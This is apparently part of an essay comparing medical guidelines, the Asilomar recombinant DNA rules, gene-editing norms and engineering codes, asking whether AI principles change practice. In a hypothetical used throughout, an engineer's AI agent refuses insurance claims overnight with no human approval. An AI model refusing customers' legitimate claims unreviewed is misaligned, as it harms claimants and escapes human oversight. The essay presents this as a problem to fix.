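For four of the recommendations, Sox's *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns* gives the percentage of cases in which care followed the panel's advice.

| Recommendation | Year starting two years before the conference | Year starting one year before | Year starting nine months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and the lymph nodes under the arm in early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
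| Test each breast tumour for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Let low-risk women with a previous caesarean try labour | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| Take an X-ray of the heart's arteries at the first admission for unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% |

Sox treats the receptor test as the apparent success. It was the only one of the four for which compliance was significantly higher after the conference than in the whole period before it. But use of the test rose by 24 percentage points between the two earlier years and by only 8 points after that. The average for the two earlier years is 66%, so 86% looks like a large improvement, although most of the rise came before the panel met. (There was also less room to improve, since 78% of cases already complied.)

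The figures for trying labour look more like the effect of a conference. They rose by 5 points between the two earlier years and by 18 points afterwards, which is about twice as fast per year. RAND found no measurable effect even here, possibly because few women in the sample qualified. Kanouse and colleagues thought this conference reached doctors unusually well because it dealt with something they already saw as a problem. A modest effect seems quite possible.

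Overall, compliance was below 50% on six of 11 criteria in the year after the conference, and it was improving more slowly than before.

Jacoby's partial explanation is that many conferences came too late to add much, because practice had already changed. For example, clinicians had already turned against radical mastectomy by the time the breast cancer panels met in 1979 and 1980. This doesn't explain the results for labour or angina, where most patients were still receiving care that differed from the recommendations.

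*Changing Practice Patterns in the Management of Primary Breast Cancer* (Kosecoff, Kanouse and Brook, 1990) analysed the records of 573 breast cancer patients in ten Washington hospitals. It found no change in the use of the recommended operation, or in how often surgeons did a biopsy first and discussed the options with the patient before operating. It concluded that recommendations don't necessarily change doctors' behaviour, even where change is possible.

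A later study with different data had a similar result, which makes it less likely that the ten hospitals, all in one state, were unusual. *The Consensus Development Program* (Sherman, Potosky and colleagues, 1992) used national cancer registry data to study the effect of a June 1987 conference on prostate cancer. The share of eligible patients receiving the recommended treatments rose no faster after the conference than before it. Three of the four researchers worked for NIH or its National Cancer Institute, so they had no obvious reason to make the programme look ineffective.

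Doctors respond slowly to single publications of other kinds too. Sox describes Harvey Fineberg's review of 28 studies that tried to trace the influence of clinical trials, which are usually stronger evidence than a panel's opinion. Only ten of the studies were good enough to analyse, and only two of those contained strong evidence that a published result had changed practice. Yet doctors did change how long they kept patients with uncomplicated heart attacks in hospital, from three weeks to one by the time Sox was writing. Practice seems to follow the research as a whole, which makes it difficult to credit any one trial or conference.

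### Possible exceptions

NIH's June 1990 conference on breast cancer might be an exception. Its statement, *Treatment of Early-Stage Breast Cancer*, endorsed breast conservation, in which surgeons remove the tumour and keep the breast. According to *Breast conservation, mastectomy and axillary surgery in New South Wales women*, many people credit the trials of the 1980s and the consensus statements that followed with an increase in this treatment from the mid-to-late 1980s to the early 1990s. The NIH statement can't explain the increase before 1990, and the trials could explain the rest.

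One surgeon gave more direct testimony about a consensus meeting held in St Gallen, Switzerland, in March 2017. Interviewed for *The challenge of equipoise*, a study of recruitment to a surgical trial, the surgeon said "people are moving that way" on conservation surgery for women with several tumours in one breast because the St Gallen meeting had taken a position on it. Practitioners rarely name a meeting as the reason for a change. But this surgeon was describing other people's behaviour, and another surgeon in the study pointed instead to evidence from large groups of patients.

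Jacoby's best example of success is a 1983 conference on liver transplants. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, needed guidance on whether to pay for the operation, and it agreed to pay soon after the panel issued its statement. Jacoby links the decision directly to the panel's recommendations. Haas would expect experts to succeed here, because an institution with power over doctors' income had a decision to make and was waiting for their advice.

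### The four stages among Ontario obstetricians

A 1989 study led by the Canadian health researcher Jonathan Lomas covers all four stages of adoption, from awareness to measured adoption. Lomas's team surveyed hospitals and obstetricians in Ontario before and after the release of a nationally endorsed, widely distributed consensus statement that recommended fewer caesareans. The team also obtained hospital discharge data to compare obstetricians' survey answers with actual practice.

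| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Awareness | 87% to 94% of obstetricians knew of the recommendations |
| Agreement | 82.5% to 85% agreed with them |
| Reported adoption | One third of hospitals and obstetricians said they had changed their practice because of them |
| Measured adoption | The caesarean rate departed only slightly from its previous upward trend |

The statement appears to have changed practice less than the surveys suggested. Obstetricians reported that their caesarean rate among women who had already had one fell from 72.2% to 61.1%, but discharge data showed that actual rates were 15% to 49% higher than reported. If the smallest of those gaps applied to the 61.1%, the real figure would be about 70%, and most of the improvement would disappear.

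The results for the other stages are weaker than they look. Only 67% of obstetricians' answers about the statement's recommendations were correct, so some of those who agreed with it probably had only a rough idea of what it said. Most of the agreement also can't be attributed to the statement, because their attitudes already matched the recommendations before its release.

Doctors overstate their compliance elsewhere too. *Predicting physician guideline compliance* reports that doctors put their own compliance with a set of guidelines at 65% on average, while a review of patients' charts put it at 54%. Self-reports can be inflated and still track behavior, which would fit a RAND finding, described in lecture notes from Columbia University, that doctors' reports of their preferred practices were strongly related to what they did. If three doctors report compliance of 80%, 60% and 40%, and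 their charts show 65%, 45% and 25%, the reports rank the doctors correctly but overstate each figure by 15 points. Surveys of AI practitioners have the same weakness, so they may be more useful for comparing groups than for estimating how many people follow a norm.

The Ontario study shows that awareness and agreement can both exceed 80% while practice barely changes, but applying its percentages to other professions would be a mistake. *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) warns that findings about adherence may not generalise, because the barriers in one setting may be absent in another. Ontario's obstetricians worked under public insurance, mostly as self-employed doctors paid by fees, and the Ontario study covered a single statement.

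### Where doctors stop

Pathman, Konrad and colleagues (1996), in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance*, proposed that a doctor becomes aware of a guideline, agrees with it, decides to adopt it, and then follows it regularly. To find the step at which doctors drop out, the researchers sent questionnaires about two vaccine recommendations to 3,014 family doctors and paediatricians in nine states. About two-thirds replied.

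| Recommendation | Aware | Agreed | Decided to adopt | Followed regularly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | 98.4% | 70.4% | 77.7% | 30.1% |
| A newer whooping cough vaccine for two later doses | 89.8% | 66.5% | 46.3% | 35.2% |

Doctors followed the two recommendations at similar rates but dropped out at different stages. Most of those who didn't follow the hepatitis B recommendation had already decided to adopt it, so further persuasion would have achieved little. With whooping cough, more than half of the doctors never decided to adopt the recommendation. All the figures are self-reported, so actual adherence may have been even lower.

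The sequence fitted about nine in ten doctors at every step. The main exception was the 11% who adopted the hepatitis B recommendation without agreeing with it. The questionnaire results don't explain why they did so. *Adopting Immunization Recommendations* (Freed, Pathman and colleagues, 1998) later extended the model to include influences from the doctor's practice and from the information itself.

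Cabana and colleagues collected 76 articles, containing 120 surveys, and sorted the reasons for not following guidelines into seven barriers. The last column of the table shows what each barrier might look like for Ines, the invented engineer whose agent refuses travel claims.

| Barrier | How often at least 10% of doctors reported it | At Ines's insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the guideline exists | 36 of 46 surveys | Ines has never heard of the principles |
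| Not knowing its content | 28 of 31 surveys | She remembers only a headline |
| Disagreeing with it | 29 of 47 cases | She thinks customers would rather have a quick answer |
| Doubting one's own ability to follow it | 15 of 19 surveys | She isn't sure how to build an approval screen |
| Doubting that it will help | 7 of 8 surveys | She expects colleagues to approve every refusal unread |
| Habit | 14 of 14 surveys | The agent has always run overnight |
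| Outside obstacles | Lack of time: 11 of 17 cases | Her team has a target for claims settled per hour |

The counts don't show which barrier matters most, because more than half of the surveys asked about only one, presumably the one the researchers already suspected. *Predicting physician guideline compliance* found that doctors who perceived more barriers reported lower compliance, but it found no significant relationship between perceived barriers and the compliance shown in their charts. Barriers may partly explain what people say about their behaviour rather than what they do.

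A few of the surveys bear on whether it matters who wrote a norm. In each of three surveys about particular guidelines, fewer than 10% of doctors objected that the writers lacked credibility or might be biased. But in one survey about guidelines in general, 85% of doctors cited a lack of credibility. Distrust of guideline writers in general evidently doesn't always extend to a specific guideline. This is mildly encouraging for organisers of closed meetings, but three surveys are very little evidence, and none of them appears to have compared open and closed drafting.

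In *Clinicians' attitudes to clinical practice guidelines*, Farquhar, Kofa and Slutsky (2002) combined 30 surveys totalling 11,611 responses. On average, 75% of clinicians called guidelines a helpful source of advice, 30% called them impractical or too rigid for individual patients, and 53% thought they were meant to cut costs. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that hostile attitudes are not the main barrier to following guidelines. Their data cover only attitudes, but the conclusion fits Ontario, where obstetricians liked the advice but changed their practice little.

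Goodwill alone has not made compliance routine either. In *Breast cancer treatment in clinical practice compared to best evidence*, Bloom, de Pouvourville and colleagues (2004) examined the records of patients of 19 cancer surgeons in the Philadelphia area. Fewer than half of the women received the treatment that guidelines recommended for their stage of disease.

### What worked better than sending out a statement

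Lomas argues in *Retailing Research* (1993) that information is necessary but is only one of many influences on a doctor's work. Fees may reward the old practice, a hospital may lack the equipment for the new one, and colleagues may disapprove. Lomas therefore recommends that hospital managers, insurers, professional bodies and patients' groups all encourage the same changes. By 1991 the American Medical Association had listed more than 1,200 practice guidelines and was adding over 300 a year, so few doctors could have kept up by reading.

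In a trial published in 1991, Lomas's team tested two kinds of local support for a guideline that encouraged women with a previous caesarean to try labour. The trial involved 76 doctors at 16 community hospitals. Some received audit and feedback, in which someone measures a professional's work against a standard and tells them the result. Others learned about the guideline from an opinion leader, a respected local colleague. A control group received neither.

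The researchers then audited the charts of all 3,552 cases. After 24 months, the doctors who had received audit and feedback were no different from the control group. Among doctors taught by an opinion leader, the rate of women trying labour was 46% higher than in the control group, and the rate of vaginal births was 85% higher. These are relative differences, so if 30% of women in the control group tried labour, about 44% would have done so in the opinion-leader group. The researchers found no harm to patients from either approach.

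This is good support for Rogers's emphasis on respected colleagues, and it comes from the same area of medicine where the Ontario statement had achieved so little. But 16 hospitals is a small sample, and later trials have found weaker effects on average.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has combined the trials of both methods. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers 24 studies. In the 18 that could be compared, the median improvement in compliance was 10.8 percentage points, with the middle half of results between 3.5 and 14.6 points. When opinion leaders worked alone and the comparison group received nothing, the median was about 9 points. Most studies included little detail about what the opinion leaders did, so the method is hard to copy. It is also uncertain whether patients' health improved.

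The latest edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) covers 292 trials. The median improvement was 2.7 points, and at least a quarter of the results showed no improvement. An average weighted toward larger samples was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). Effects tended to be larger when professionals had more room to improve, saw their own results next to those of top performers, and received a specific plan. Effects also tended to be larger when a local colleague they knew was involved, so feedback probably works best when combined with such a colleague's involvement.

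The trials involved different tasks and starting points, so the two medians don't show that opinion leaders are four times as effective. Both methods seem to work better than publication alone, but neither transforms a profession.

Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) show why such trials need a control group. They tested whether opinion leaders combined with feedback could change how doctors treated heart attacks. The programme sped up the use of some beneficial drugs, such as aspirin, but did not increase the use of a riskier clot-dissolving treatment in elderly patients. Use of lidocaine, which doctors were already abandoning, fell by about half in both the programme and control groups. Without the control group, researchers would have credited the programme with that fall.

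### Oaths and professional codes

Doctors also have general ethical texts, which are closer in style to AI principles than a recommendation about caesareans is. The evidence that these texts affect practice is weaker, because it relies on doctors' own reports of what influences them.

Antiel, Curlin and colleagues surveyed practising American doctors in 2009 for *The impact of medical school oaths and other professional codes of ethics* (2011). Nearly 80% of the 1,032 respondents had taken part in an oath ceremony at medical school, but only 26% said the oath had significantly influenced their practice or given them moral guidance (American Medical News, 2011). By comparison, 90% relied on their personal sense of right and wrong, 28% on religious faith and 16% on the American Medical Association's code of ethics (Becker's ASC Review, *Just 26% of Physicians Say Hippocratic Oath Strongly Influences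 Their Decisions*).

These answers may understate the influence of oaths and codes. Someone who absorbed a profession's norms as a student might well experience them 20 years later as a personal sense of right and wrong. Davis would add that a code can help doctors stand together against an employer even if they seldom think about it. Still, 16% is low for the code of a well-established profession, and texts from AI meetings come without the training or ceremony that medicine provides.

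*Millennial physicians opting out of the Hippocratic Oath in favor of alternatives*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a Medscape poll of more than 2,600 doctors in which 70% of those aged 65 or over found the oath very meaningful, compared with 39% of those under 34. A single poll can't show whether doctors come to value the oath over a career or younger generations care less about it.

People can fail to carry out even a widely accepted duty when it is unpleasant. A national survey by Campbell and colleagues, summarised by the Commonwealth Fund, found that 45% of doctors who had known of an impaired or incompetent colleague in the previous three years had failed to report one at least once. I.M. Matters' *Not all doctors fully disclose errors, pharma ties, bad prognoses, survey finds* (2012) reports that a tenth of doctors in another survey had told a patient something untrue in the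 previous year.

According to *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023*, 70% of British medical schools use an oath, but the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, doesn't require one or record who has taken one. The Council relies instead on its own published standards, *Good Medical Practice*.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Clinical recommendations are specific and checkable in a way that most AI principles are not. A researcher can see from a patient's file whether the hospital tested a tumour for oestrogen receptors. To check whether humans stayed accountable where the stakes were highest, someone would first have to decide what counts as high stakes and what an accountable human has to do.

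Even the NIH statements drew complaints about vagueness. Baratz quotes an early fear that they would be "bland generalities that represent the lowest common denominator of a debate". Researchers who analysed 24 of them recommended practical, detailed guidance for particular groups of patients, and NIH began asking panels for a short conclusions section. Twice, a science writer joined a panel to help with the text, but the panelists rejected the edits.

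Specific advice backed by clinical research changed doctors' practice little, so merely publishing broad AI principles will probably change engineers' practice even less. The AI texts most comparable to that medical advice are narrow ones, such as the Singapore principle of least privilege.

AI practice may be easier to change in one respect. An obstetrician makes a new decision with each patient and can slip back into old habits, but once Ines builds the approval step, it applies to every large refusal until somebody removes it. Her employer can also order her to build it, whereas most of Ontario's doctors worked for themselves. One manager's decision could therefore change practice throughout an insurer, while changing practice across a province would require persuading many doctors.

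RAND's method would transfer well to AI if companies allowed it. Researchers could choose ten insurers, define a few checkable actions that fit the Dumfries House Principles, and compare claims logs from the two years before December 2026 with those from the two years after. The earlier logs already exist, but researchers would need to request them before the insurers delete them.

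## Recombinant DNA, gene editing and engineering codes

NIH left doctors free to ignore the statements of its consensus panels, but it made the recommendations of a closed expert meeting on genetic engineering a condition of research funding. The meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, the same conference centre where AI experts met in 2017. It is the best-known case of a profession following norms set by a small invited group, but it is unclear how much the funding condition, rather than the meeting itself, led researchers to comply.

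### From a letter to a condition of funding

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 colleagues persuaded Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to postpone an experiment that would have put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. New techniques soon made such experiments much easier. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

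In the same letter, scientists asked NIH for guidelines and called for an international meeting (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). NIH's advisory committee dates from October 1974, four months before the meeting (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). So a funder was already waiting for the scientists' advice, an advantage that none of the closed AI meetings described earlier seems to have had.

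Berg chose the final guest list. Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, puts the attendance at about 150 scientists, 90 of them American, while Blue and Hogan give 140. Sixteen journalists could also attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists should not make these decisions without the public, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

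On the last evening, lawyers explained how scientists could be held legally liable if their experiments harmed anyone. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that the talk frightened many listeners and encouraged them to agree on something. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and presented it the next morning. Berg had hoped to avoid formal ballots, but the participants voted, and only four or five opposed the statement. One was Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the new techniques, who protested that he had not seen the final wording.

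The next day NIH's committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States. Full guidelines followed in mid-1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical and a biological rating. The physical ratings ran from P1 to P4. P1 required ordinary laboratory practice, P3 required keeping the whole laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. At the middle biological rating, researchers had to use a strain of bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

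An inspector could use a pressure gauge to check a P3 laboratory, but most AI principles can't be checked with an instrument. The NIH guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a notice in the US government's official journal. A laboratory that followed the guidelines in 1977 was therefore doing more than the Asilomar meeting had recommended.

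### How far scientists complied without penalties

The 1974 moratorium is the best evidence that scientists would follow such a norm without a funder enforcing it. Grace reports that everyone observed it, including people who disagreed with it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama who had not signed the letter, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun.

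This evidence is weaker than it looks. The claim of universal compliance comes partly from Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise the meeting, and nobody inspected every laboratory. The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the scientists who proposed it had kept the list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. A scientist who secretly broke the moratorium would have gained little, because scientific credit comes from publishing.

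An earlier agreement in the same field went less well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, worried about sharing certain hybrid viruses, so NIH asked outside researchers to sign a memorandum before they received samples. Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep to it. They had made a written promise, unlike most of the scientists who observed the moratorium. The moratorium may have held better because the whole field was watching it, while hardly anyone would notice what a laboratory did with a sample.

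### What the funder added

NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters argues that researchers were likely to follow the guidelines because they knew they could lose their funding for a violation. Walters may be partial, since he served three terms on NIH's committee and admired its work, but two known violations support his argument.

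The first took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, describes how Axel Ullrich, a researcher there, copied the rat insulin gene using a vector, a piece of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria. NIH's committee had approved the vector, but NIH's director had not yet certified it. Ullrich's team learned of the mistake on 1 March 1977. William Rutter, who headed the laboratory, discussed it with NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. The team then repeated the work with a certified vector. When Rutter and a colleague announced the result in May, they didn't mention the breach.

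The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had worked so fast when a Harvard group needed much longer for similar experiments. Rivals know roughly how long an experiment should take, so they can sometimes detect a breach that no inspector has seen.

Ullrich's team evidently knew about the guidelines and was willing to destroy valuable work to comply with them. Either fear of losing grants or respect for the rules could explain this. Neither Ullrich nor Rutter appears on Fredrickson's list of Asilomar participants, although several UCSF colleagues do. This only weakly supports the argument from participation, because most scientists who complied had not been at Asilomar either. Cook-Deegan adds that the certified vector was less safe than the one Ullrich had used first, so obeying the rule made this experiment slightly riskier.

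The second violation was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy. After an investigation, NIH restricted Cline's existing grants and made it harder for him to get new ones for three years, penalties the meeting itself could not have imposed.

The funder's power also explains how people could comply without agreeing. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind and voted against the Asilomar statement. He still waited, and later complained that for a couple of years he "just thought about regulations, not about science".

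### Laboratories outside NIH's reach

Companies are the best test of what happened without enforcement by the funder, because the guidelines did not bind them. Johnson reported in 1982 that most had decided to comply. Genentech and Eli Lilly, which were developing drugs with the new methods, submitted their plans to NIH's committee for review. Berg told Grace that industry conformed more than almost any academic centre.

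Berg said companies followed the safety rules because their laboratories were in the middle of towns. If neighbours had learned that a company was ignoring the rules, they might have picketed it until it closed, and he reasoned that secure facilities were cheaper than closing. Companies also had reason to fear new laws. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research within a few years, though none passed, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some of it.

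So a norm can spread beyond the institution that enforces it. But the companies' example doesn't show that the meeting was enough on its own, because they also faced public anger, possible lawsuits and the threat of legislation. The evidence that they complied is also thin. Berg was recalling events from more than 30 years earlier, and nobody with authority over the companies had checked their laboratories for NIH.

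A funder can lose its influence over research, as the US government did with in vitro fertilisation. From 1980 it could not fund this research because the board that had to review such projects had closed. The research continued at private centres, according to Cook-Deegan. In 1988 a technology office that advised Congress concluded that the government had given up its most direct way of preventing unacceptable practices.

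In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar meeting, and a colleague proposed turning NIH's guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The NIH committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that received NIH money. If it had voted the other way, researchers could have seen whether compliance fell without penalties.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, credit scientists' engagement for four decades of successful self-regulation under the NIH guidelines. But scientists soon had little reason to break the guidelines, because in July 1981 NIH exempted research that used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which appeared in about 80% of studies.

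The meeting probably did the most to shape the early rules and get leading scientists to accept them. The participants also ran laboratories, and they explained the restrictions to their staff when they returned. The funder probably did the most to keep costly rules in force after 1976. Scientists had shown that they would pause for a few months without penalties, but there is no good evidence that they would have paid for airlocks without them.

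### The anniversary meetings of 2000 and 2025

Twenty-five years later, many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar with philosophers, historians, lawyers and government officials. Blue and Hogan report that the participants thought the 1975 model was no longer suitable, for three reasons. Opinions about biotechnology had become so polarised that consensus might be impossible. Disputes over genetically modified food had shown that scientists could not settle public concerns by declaring a product safe. And many scientists now had a financial interest in the technology they would be regulating.

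The funder's influence also weakened as industry spent more on research. According to Walters, federal spending on American health research rose from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion between 1986 and 1995, while industry's rose from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. The federal share of the combined total fell from 52% to 42%, so conditions attached to public grants reached a smaller part of the field each year, even though the grants were growing.

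Berg gave Grace another reason the model might not transfer. He thought the 1975 meeting worked because it kept to scientific questions, and that similar efforts on stem cells and genetically modified food failed because ethics, religion and politics came first. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Most AI principles concern fairness, accountability and human control, the kind of question Berg's meeting avoided.

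The fiftieth-anniversary meeting produced 27 separate "entreaties" rather than a single conclusion, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports that about 300 people from six continents spent four days at Asilomar in February 2025. They discussed synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the combination of AI and biotechnology, among other subjects.

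Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that an entreaty needed the names of at least 30 participants. That is about 10% of those present, whereas each of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles needed the support of 90%. The lower threshold lets a minority put a precise demand on record, but a funder that wanted to enforce the outcome would first have to choose among 27 texts.

Complaints about legitimacy continued despite the wider guest list. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that campaign groups, scientists and academics challenged any proposals from the meeting before it had ended. In *On Trust* (2025), Kong, a participant, fondly described the gathering as a "collective bubble".

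### He Jiankui and the gene-editing meetings

In gene editing, the norm came from prominent meetings but no funder backed it. In January 2015 Berg helped organise a meeting, modelled on Asilomar, where scientists, bioethicists and lawyers discussed germline editing, which changes DNA in ways that later generations can inherit. A larger international summit followed in Washington that December. Its organising committee stated that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing to create a baby until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

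In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He very probably knew about the norm. In January 2017 he had attended an invitation-only workshop on gene editing in Berkeley, California, whose organisers included Jennifer Doudna, a leading figure in the 2015 meetings. Some American scientists who knew of his plans later said they had advised him against them. He had also written an article on the ethics of editing embryos, which a journal published in the week of the announcement and later retracted.

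That article suggests partial agreement. It accepted gene editing for families affected by serious disease and rejected it for vanity, but did not require broad agreement in society before the first attempt. The summit didn't specify who would decide when society had agreed, so a scientist who wanted to go ahead could treat the norm as advice about the right conditions and judge for himself whether he had met them.

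Chinese rules from 2003 already prohibited using genetically altered embryos for pregnancy, but they carried no clear criminal penalty, and enforcement came too late. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. It found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics review documents, so he probably knew that a real committee might refuse approval.

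Cline's case was similar. Both men knew that others would object, so another statement of principles would have told them nothing new. They went ahead in secret, and an institution with real power later punished each of them.

One violation doesn't show that the norm failed everywhere. Many laboratories had the skill to edit an embryo, and most scientists seem to have held back. No one knows how many did so because of the 2015 meetings, since a scientist might also have feared harming a child, breaking a national law or ruining a career. Any count would also miss secret attempts, and the twins became known when they did largely because the scientist who created them wanted recognition.

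### How engineering codes bind

Engineering enforces its rules mainly through licences, including on people who did not help write them. Each US state has a board that licenses professional engineers. Applicants usually need an accredited degree, about four years of experience and passes in two exams. Only a licensed engineer can approve the plans for most bridges and public buildings. The boards' rules of conduct overlap with the engineering societies' codes but have legal force, and a board can fine engineers who break them or take away their licences.

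In 1981, two walkways collapsed at a hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design, and an appeals court upheld its decision. The engineers could not avoid this penalty by leaving a professional society, as an ACM member could avoid one imposed by the ACM.

Courts can also use a code to protect people who follow it. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a professional code may sometimes express public policy, so an employer who fires someone for obeying it could be liable. The employee, a doctor, lost her case, but the ruling gives some legal support to Davis's idea that a code makes it easier to refuse an order.

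Degree courses spread knowledge of the codes. ABET, which accredits American engineering and computing degrees, requires programmes to teach students to recognise their ethical responsibilities. A graduate of an accredited course has therefore probably encountered a professional code at least once, although this does not show that graduates follow it.

Licensing is far from universal even among engineers. The United States has roughly half a million licensed engineers. Engineers who design bridges for cities usually work under a licensing board, but many states exempt those who design a manufacturer's own products, such as washing machines.

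### Why software is different

Most software work requires no licence. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers asked for the licence, so most engineers had no reason to take the exam.

The professional societies don't cover most of the field either. ACM has about 100,000 members worldwide. Even if all of them were American software developers, they would make up only 6% of the roughly 1.7 million in the United States. IEEE, the engineering association, has more than 400,000 members, but many work on electrical equipment and other hardware. Many non-members may know the codes anyway, although only 37% of the professionals in the ACM code experiment knew that ACM had one. Asking licensed civil engineers the same question would provide a useful comparison.

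Compulsory membership might not be enough either, because of how the codes are written. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, argue that codes for software engineers are too general to guide them. A developer can pick whichever value suits the project, follow a gut feeling, or use the code afterwards to justify what the team has already built. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens.

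Gogoll and colleagues use a robot that cares for elderly people as their main example. Politicians decide whether such robots are acceptable, managers decide whether to build one, and a project team decides what it should do. Developers come last, and they might be able to store a patient's video more privately, or avoid storing it, but they can't determine from a code's principle of respect for human dignity whether that is enough. Gogoll and colleagues recommend that development teams discuss such choices as they work.

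Vagueness explains only part of the difference from civil engineering, because an engineer's duty to protect the public is about as vague as anything in the ACM code. Civil engineers also have building codes, which specify such things as the loads a floor must carry. These codes make the general duty easier to enforce, because a board can point to a technical standard that the engineer ignored. An AI principle without such a standard is harder to enforce.

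### Conditions that AI shares

The cases differ in at least four ways that could affect compliance.

| Case | Specificity of the rule | Size of the community | Visibility of breaches | Power of the intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 to 1982 | High | Small | Fairly high, since scientists publish and rivals compare notes | High where NIH paid |
| Embryo editing, 2015 to 2018 | Mixed: a clear restriction with vague conditions for lifting it | Larger and international | Low until someone announces a birth | Low beforehand, high afterwards in China |
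| Civil engineering | High, through technical standards | Large, but licensed | Fairly high, through inspections and collapses | High |
| Software | Low | Very large | Low | Low for societies, high for employers |
| AI | Mostly low | Large and varied | Low inside companies | High for employers, but no common funder |

AI has some things in common with recombinant DNA in 1975. Leading researchers have warned about their own field, the size of the risk is uncertain, and companies have a reason to regulate themselves before a government does. Some AI norms are also quite specific. Least privilege, for example, is more like a containment level than a call for fairness.

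The less favourable conditions matter more for ordinary practitioners. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that consensus was easier in 1975 because the field was small and commercial pressure weaker. The 150 people at Asilomar included many heads of the relevant laboratories, but no meeting of that size could include the managers of every bank, hospital and insurer that uses AI. No single funder pays for most of their work, either. If Ines's agent refuses claims overnight, no rival will notice, because the evidence stays in her company's log.

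The comparison fits the largest AI developers better, because there are few of them, their senior staff attend the meetings, and outsiders can test the models they release. Even there, the 1975 case covers only part of the problem, because most AI practitioners build or adapt products. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* points out that the Asilomar rules were for academic research and that standards for the biotechnology industry's products came later.

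These cases can't show which norms succeed in general. The recombinant DNA guidelines had specific rules, a small community, fairly visible breaches and a powerful funder, while software codes had none of these advantages, so we can't tell which of the four mattered most or whether two would have been enough. The cases are also famous because of how they turned out. Asilomar became a model because people thought it had worked, and He Jiankui became a warning because he broke the norm so publicly. A fairer test would start with a complete list of expert meetings that asked scientists or engineers to change their practice, including forgotten ones, and record the four conditions for each before checking whether anyone complied.
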